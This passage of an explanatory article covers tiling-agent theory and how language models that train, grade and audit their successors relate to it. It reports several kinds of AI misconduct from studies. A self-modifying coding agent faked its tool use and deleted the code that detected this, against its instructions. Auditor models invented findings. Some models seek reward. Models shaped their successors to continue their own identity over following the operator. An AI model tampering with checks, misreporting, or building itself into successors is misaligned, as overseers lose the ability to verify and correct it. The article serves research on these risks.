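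Line 3 corresponds to the step that the proof-based agent of 2013 could not take. A UDT 1.0 agent has to infer "this response is as good as the best" from "my other self judged this response best", and it can do so if we assume Faith in Joint Argmax. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this assumption, but Demski and colleagues do not construct an agent whose beliefs satisfy both it and the other assumptions. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

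### How strong the assumptions are

Demski and colleagues identify one assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, as a weak point. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. They write that it "almost" violates the Vingean principle, since the agent must judge the value of its future choice as accurately as if it could foresee the choice. An agent that overestimates that value can also satisfy the assumption. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent will trust itself, whether or not that trust is warranted.

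The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 work on probabilistic self-reference offers a way to handle these without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out.

Limited Self-Modification excludes most of the changes that matter in practice. Theorem 3 covers only a change to the agent's response in one situation, but an agent that builds a new successor may change its responses to thousands of situations at once. Demski and colleagues expect that this limit can be loosened considerably, but they doubt that it can be removed entirely for an agent that learns. Such an agent finds out whether a change was good by observing its consequences. If the change is permanent, or sets off an endless chain of further changes, the agent never sees all the consequences.

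The theorems also treat self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects the agent knows in advance and which always work. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, written for the 2025 ILIAD conference on alignment theory, removes this division. In its model, the agent assigns any action some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking. This is more realistic, since an agent can damage itself through an action it never meant as a self-modification. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

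Even if every assumption held, the theorems would show only that an agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself. It might still be indifferent and make the change for no particular reason. The theorems also don't show that the preserved goals are good, since a paperclip maximizer that follows UDT can satisfy every assumption.

All three theorems use a single set of beliefs and a single utility function, so they concern an agent that judges its own choices. They don't yet cover a person judging an AI whose beliefs and values may differ from the person's.

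### Agents that cannot finish their calculations

A realistic theorem must cover agents that lack the time to work out everything their beliefs imply. MIRI researchers had earlier developed reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets an agent have beliefs about itself. But Demski points out that these oracles work by giving a computation advance access to the output of any computation, including its own. An agent with such an oracle could look up what its successor will do, so it would never face the Vingean problem.

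Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, does not require this kind of foresight. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for improving those probabilities over time. For example, the rules of arithmetic fix the 10^100th digit of π, but nobody has the computing power to find it, so a sensible reasoner might give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this doubt, because it requires certainty about anything that follows logically from what one already knows.

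A logical inductor works like a betting market in which the price of a statement serves as its probability. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader who notices a pattern that the prices don't reflect can profit from it until they do, though the inductor is never free of mistakes. The inductor can also have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, which Theorem 3 requires.

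Logical induction does not combine easily with UDT. A UDT agent relies on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet done much computation. The agent might therefore permanently keep commitments that made sense only under badly mistaken early beliefs.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to describe what they want instead. Omega's coin may now be biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after the practice flips it actually saw, the agent should estimate the chance of heads from those flips and pay if it is below 10/11, the point at which the expected loss equals the expected gain. But if Omega averages over every sequence of practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and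 always pay. UDT therefore uses new information unless there is a good reason not to. If it treated what an agent learns by thinking the same way, the agent could outgrow its bad early beliefs.

This requires defining what the agent "observes" when it thinks. Demski and colleagues suggest using its complete list of beliefs. But a logical inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any of those statements, so the inductor gives it no probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat added rules for such long statements, so that each change in the inductor's probabilities counts as ordinary learning from a new observation. The rules are still too permissive, because they allow an inductor to be certain that its probabilities will never change, even though they do.

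Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further rules would make a version of UDT 1.0 work for logical inductors and lead to tiling theorems that are more realistic but "still woefully unrealistic". An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a poor version of UDT and no tiling theorem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also mentions a colleague's limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction.

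### From self-trust to trust in AI

Solving all of this might still reveal little about when people can trust AI. Demski thinks the work on logical induction mainly addresses trust between AI systems whose values are already fixed. In existing models of an AI that learns what people want, the people usually know their own values. He wants to model people who are unsure of their values, and eventually groups of people who disagree or who use different concepts from the AI's to describe the world. He has not yet proved any theorems about these cases.

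His priorities have since moved closer to the human-to-AI question. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes the research he supervises at that training program for AI safety researchers, he gives perfecting decision theory a lower priority than modeling something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. He now uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other. Both learn from observations in the ordinary way, without UDT.

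In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns began adapting a criterion from philosophical work on deferring to experts. Roughly, a person trusts an AI's estimates if, for any quantity and any number t, learning that the AI's estimate is at least t would make the person's own estimate at least t. A person with this kind of trust expects to do at least as well by letting the AI choose for them as by picking any particular option themselves. The criterion doesn't require the person to predict the AI's choice, so it is consistent with the Vingean principle.

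It does assume that the AI uses its estimates on the person's behalf. The work concerns what an AI should aim at, and doesn't address how to ensure that training gives it that aim. It also doesn't cover self-fulfilling predictions. Claude has produced Lean proofs for the project, but Demski has several times found large gaps between Claude's English description of a result and the statement that Lean verified. He has been working through the results himself, because Lean can't check whether a theorem models trust well.

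## Do language-model agents that train or oversee successors face these problems?

Language-model agents face the Vingean part of the problem but mostly avoid the Löbian part. An agent that helps train a more capable model can't predict in detail what that model will do, so it has to judge the model on more general evidence. But the agent has no fixed axioms and doesn't wait for a proof before it acts, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from trusting a successor. The more likely failures are that it trusts a successor too easily or shapes one in ways nobody intended.

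AI developers already use language models to help train and oversee their successors. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) describes models that generate training data for their successors, evaluate unfinished versions and steer training runs. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, states that leading developers increasingly rely on AI auditors to examine new models before release.

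### One model trains another

Suppose a company uses its current model, A, to help train a more capable model, B. A picks the examples that B learns from. B then attempts millions of tasks, A grades its answers, and a training algorithm makes B more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. Finally, A tests B, and the company's engineers decide whether to release it.

In Demski's terms, B is the trustee, and A and the engineers are its two trustors. A can change B through every example and grade, while the engineers can retrain B or refuse to release it. The engineers also have to trust A, because they will read only a tiny fraction of its grades.

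Modification here differs greatly from modification in the theory. In Demski's third theorem, a self-modifying action forces a known response in one other situation. When A raises a grade from 6 to 7, the training algorithm slightly changes an enormous number of weights, and A can't predict which of B's later answers will differ. A may be considering only whether the current answer is correct, and not B's future behavior.

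The goal and the axioms have no clear counterparts either. The 2013 agent had a goal written in formal logic, and Demski's agents have a utility function. A is guided by written instructions, such as a grading guide, and by the habits it got from training. It couldn't write down its full standard for a good answer, so it is unclear what it would mean for B to have the same goal.

The problem of inferring "this answer is good" from "B judged this answer best" does carry over. If B writes a proof in Lean, a computer can check it and A doesn't need to trust B. But if B recommends a surprising research plan, A may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or bad. A can then reject whatever it doesn't understand, which wastes B's extra ability, or rely on B's track record and explanations. More careful grading won't remove this choice entirely, since a company that could get all the best answers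 from A wouldn't need B.

The company has an advantage over the agents in the 2013 theory. A parent agent in that theory had to approve its child before the child had done anything, but the company's engineers can run B many times, compare it with other models and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

### Tests in place of proofs

If testing works well enough, the company may not need a theory of trust. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used scores on coding benchmarks instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires.

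The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and a way of working. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

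After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved code also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system had not used during the search. It solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. Two changes on the path to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

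One of the agents also gamed its test. The language model sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool, with invented results. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the software insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was faking. They then ran the system for 150 rounds to reduce the fakes. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the test. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. It still faked its tool use, but the detector could no longer catch it. The detector's code was hidden from the agents, and such gaming happened more often when they could see it.

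This experiment does not test tiling, because an outside program selects which agents survive and no agent has to decide whether to trust its successor. The language model inside the agents, which supplies most of their dispositions, also never changes. The experiment does show that benchmark scores can guide a long series of useful changes, and that an agent can defeat a test if it can edit the evidence the test relies on. One descendant of the system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, comes a little closer to the tiling question. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as rating an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants.

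The company could also train a model to do the testing. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and find hidden behaviors that the researchers had planted. Their first two ways of rewarding this auditor failed because it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and devoted half of the training to avoiding false alarms. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. This supports the idea that a weaker model can learn to examine others. But the researchers could check the auditor's findings against the behaviors they had planted, and nobody has such a list for a new model. They also cite a finding that auditing systems in current use largely fail against models hardened to resist them.

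Demski gives a general reason for caution on his MATS page. Intelligent agents can break patterns that otherwise hold reliably, and often do so deliberately. Unlike a bridge, a model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Engineers who rely on tests also need a reason to expect the same behavior after release.

### Can part of the system stay fixed?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't change the language model, the archive or the rule for picking parents. The commenter who asked Demski about learning algorithms whose top level never changes thought current deep learning was an example. Nobody knows what algorithm a trained network has learned, but the network doesn't fully rewrite the process that trains it.

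Demski replied that the unknown algorithm is the difficulty, because a network whose computation nobody understands might contain inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. He added that studying where training would eventually settle isn't enough, because interesting systems take too long to settle. The commenter answered that good guarantees about the whole system would have to show that such inner agents were too well contained to improve themselves, but doubted that people were anywhere near competent enough to design training that well.

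A fixed algorithm also restricts the company's training less than it might seem. The same algorithm can make B careful or reckless depending on the examples and grades that A supplies. If A contained an inner agent of the kind Demski describes, that agent could influence B without changing the algorithm. To prevent this, the company would have to control the examples and grades as well.

Some developers already let agents change the top level. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Agents that keep learning after release would also make the top level less fixed. At present, developers make the last change to a model's weights, so safety training can come at the end. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that continual learning would remove this advantage,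 and that an agent might revise its own goals while reasoning about them. A companion post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, recommends that agents store what they learn as text, as far as possible, so that people can read and undo it.

### Changes that no agent chooses

No agent approves the individual changes that training makes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as a selection process in which patterns of thought that lead to rewarded actions gain influence and others lose it.

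A trait can therefore spread without anyone rewarding it. Suppose that half of B's answers have a confident tone, and that A rewards only correctness. If 60% of the confident answers and 40% of the others are correct, and each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its average reward, the confident share rises from 50% to 60%. The Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution, gives the same increase as the covariance of the trait with the reward, divided by the average reward, or 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

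*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simple demonstration with 512 prompts, each with 16 possible actions. The researchers linked a trait to the quality of the actions but left it out of the reward. Traits became more common when they were positively correlated with reward and rarer when the correlation was negative.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives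 a similar result. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that can get reinforcement from all of them.

Evidence that real models become reward-seekers is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect.

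None of this work tests tiling, because no agent in it decides whether a trait should survive, but it does matter for trust. If B learned to seek reward, it would aim for high grades from A, and it would look best on exactly what A checked. A could also want B to be honest and still produce a dishonest model, because A shapes B's traits only through the grades it gives.

Grading can go badly wrong even without a more capable successor. A model that grades itself without an outside standard can lose even its own identity. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on scores from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, with no criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and the runs all ended up somewhat different. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, while trained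 versions claimed to be anything from another company's model to the "Guardian Angel of China". One learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and most of the prompts asked the model about itself, which probably encouraged such results.

The examples that A supplies can carry traits too. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for instance, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, which had no visible connection to cats. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

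The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in two small open models. They found it when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it was strongest when the add-on was medium-sized. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before a conversation. In one set-up, a student model whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

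Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's own training service. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that service, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation covers those models. In their experiments, the teacher and student began as the same model, whereas B would probably differ a good deal from A. Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that A's quirks would reach B. It isn't evidence about tiling, since the teacher never chooses to pass anything on.

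### What models choose for their successors

Two experiments from late 2026 come closer to the tiling question, because in both the model itself makes the choice.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In some of the 54 runs the model was given no goal, in others it was asked to make itself happier, and in others it was asked to make itself better. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine, and in another it was still making changes at version 101.

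Stroganov then checked whether the adopted changes were improvements by the model's earlier standard. The model answered one of its own test questions under both the old prompt and the new one. Then the same model, under the old prompt, picked the better answer without being told which was which. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers were shown in the opposite order.

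| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

This is close to asking whether a parent endorses its successor. GPT-5.1 repeatedly adopted versions that it rated as worse in blind comparisons. Christiano had argued that an agent needs no special principle of self-trust if it doesn't predictably misjudge its successors. In this small sample, GPT-5.1 consistently misjudged them by adopting longer prompts that produced wordier and less concrete answers.

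The values stated in the prompts, such as honesty and curiosity, survived even 100 rewrites. This may not be tiling, because the weights never changed and each new version may simply have restated the same trained values. Stroganov also measured only the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Some properties did disappear. For example, when GPT-4o was supposed to make itself happier, its prompts had stopped mentioning that it was an AI by the tenth version. Because every successor had the same weights as its parent, the experiment provides little evidence about the Vingean problem of judging a more capable successor.

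Hao and Ho asked models about a more capable successor, but only in hypothetical scenarios. They trained five open models to use "I" for different things: their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text included nothing about what a model should want. They then told each model that it had developed a much more capable successor under an operator's instructions, and asked how to set it up.

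The original models chose a successor that follows the operator in 96% of responses. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose one in only 41% to 46% of responses, and in 43% to 48% they made the successor a continuation of themselves. When each model could adjust the successor's training data in a second question, the models gave the largest share to the data that taught their own idea of "I" in 67% to 88% of responses.

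The original models also favored their own preferences in a third scenario, where no backup would remain. About 98% of their responses gave the successor the same preferences. None of the options there mentioned obeying the operator, which may explain why the result differs from the first answer. These choices fit the old prediction that agents will build successors that share their goals. But the models only picked options from a list, and Hao and Ho trained each version just once. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar multiple-choice question, in which the bad option is to secretly align a successor with one's own values. Answers to such questions don't show what a model would do with real training data.

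*angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes a test in which the weights do change. Researchers would train a set of principles into a model, ask it to reflect on and revise them, train it on its own reasoning, and see whether it becomes more stable over time. The post also recommends more theoretical work on when values stay stable, and cites MIRI's research on tiling agents and Vingean reflection as a precedent.

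Demski thinks AI could speed up that theoretical work, though he once complained that models did more harm than good because they made up convincing but false proofs. Lean can now catch such proofs. If the research goes well, he expects it to produce advice for people who build language models. According to his MATS page, he is trying to guess some of that advice so that machine-learning researchers can start working on it sooner.
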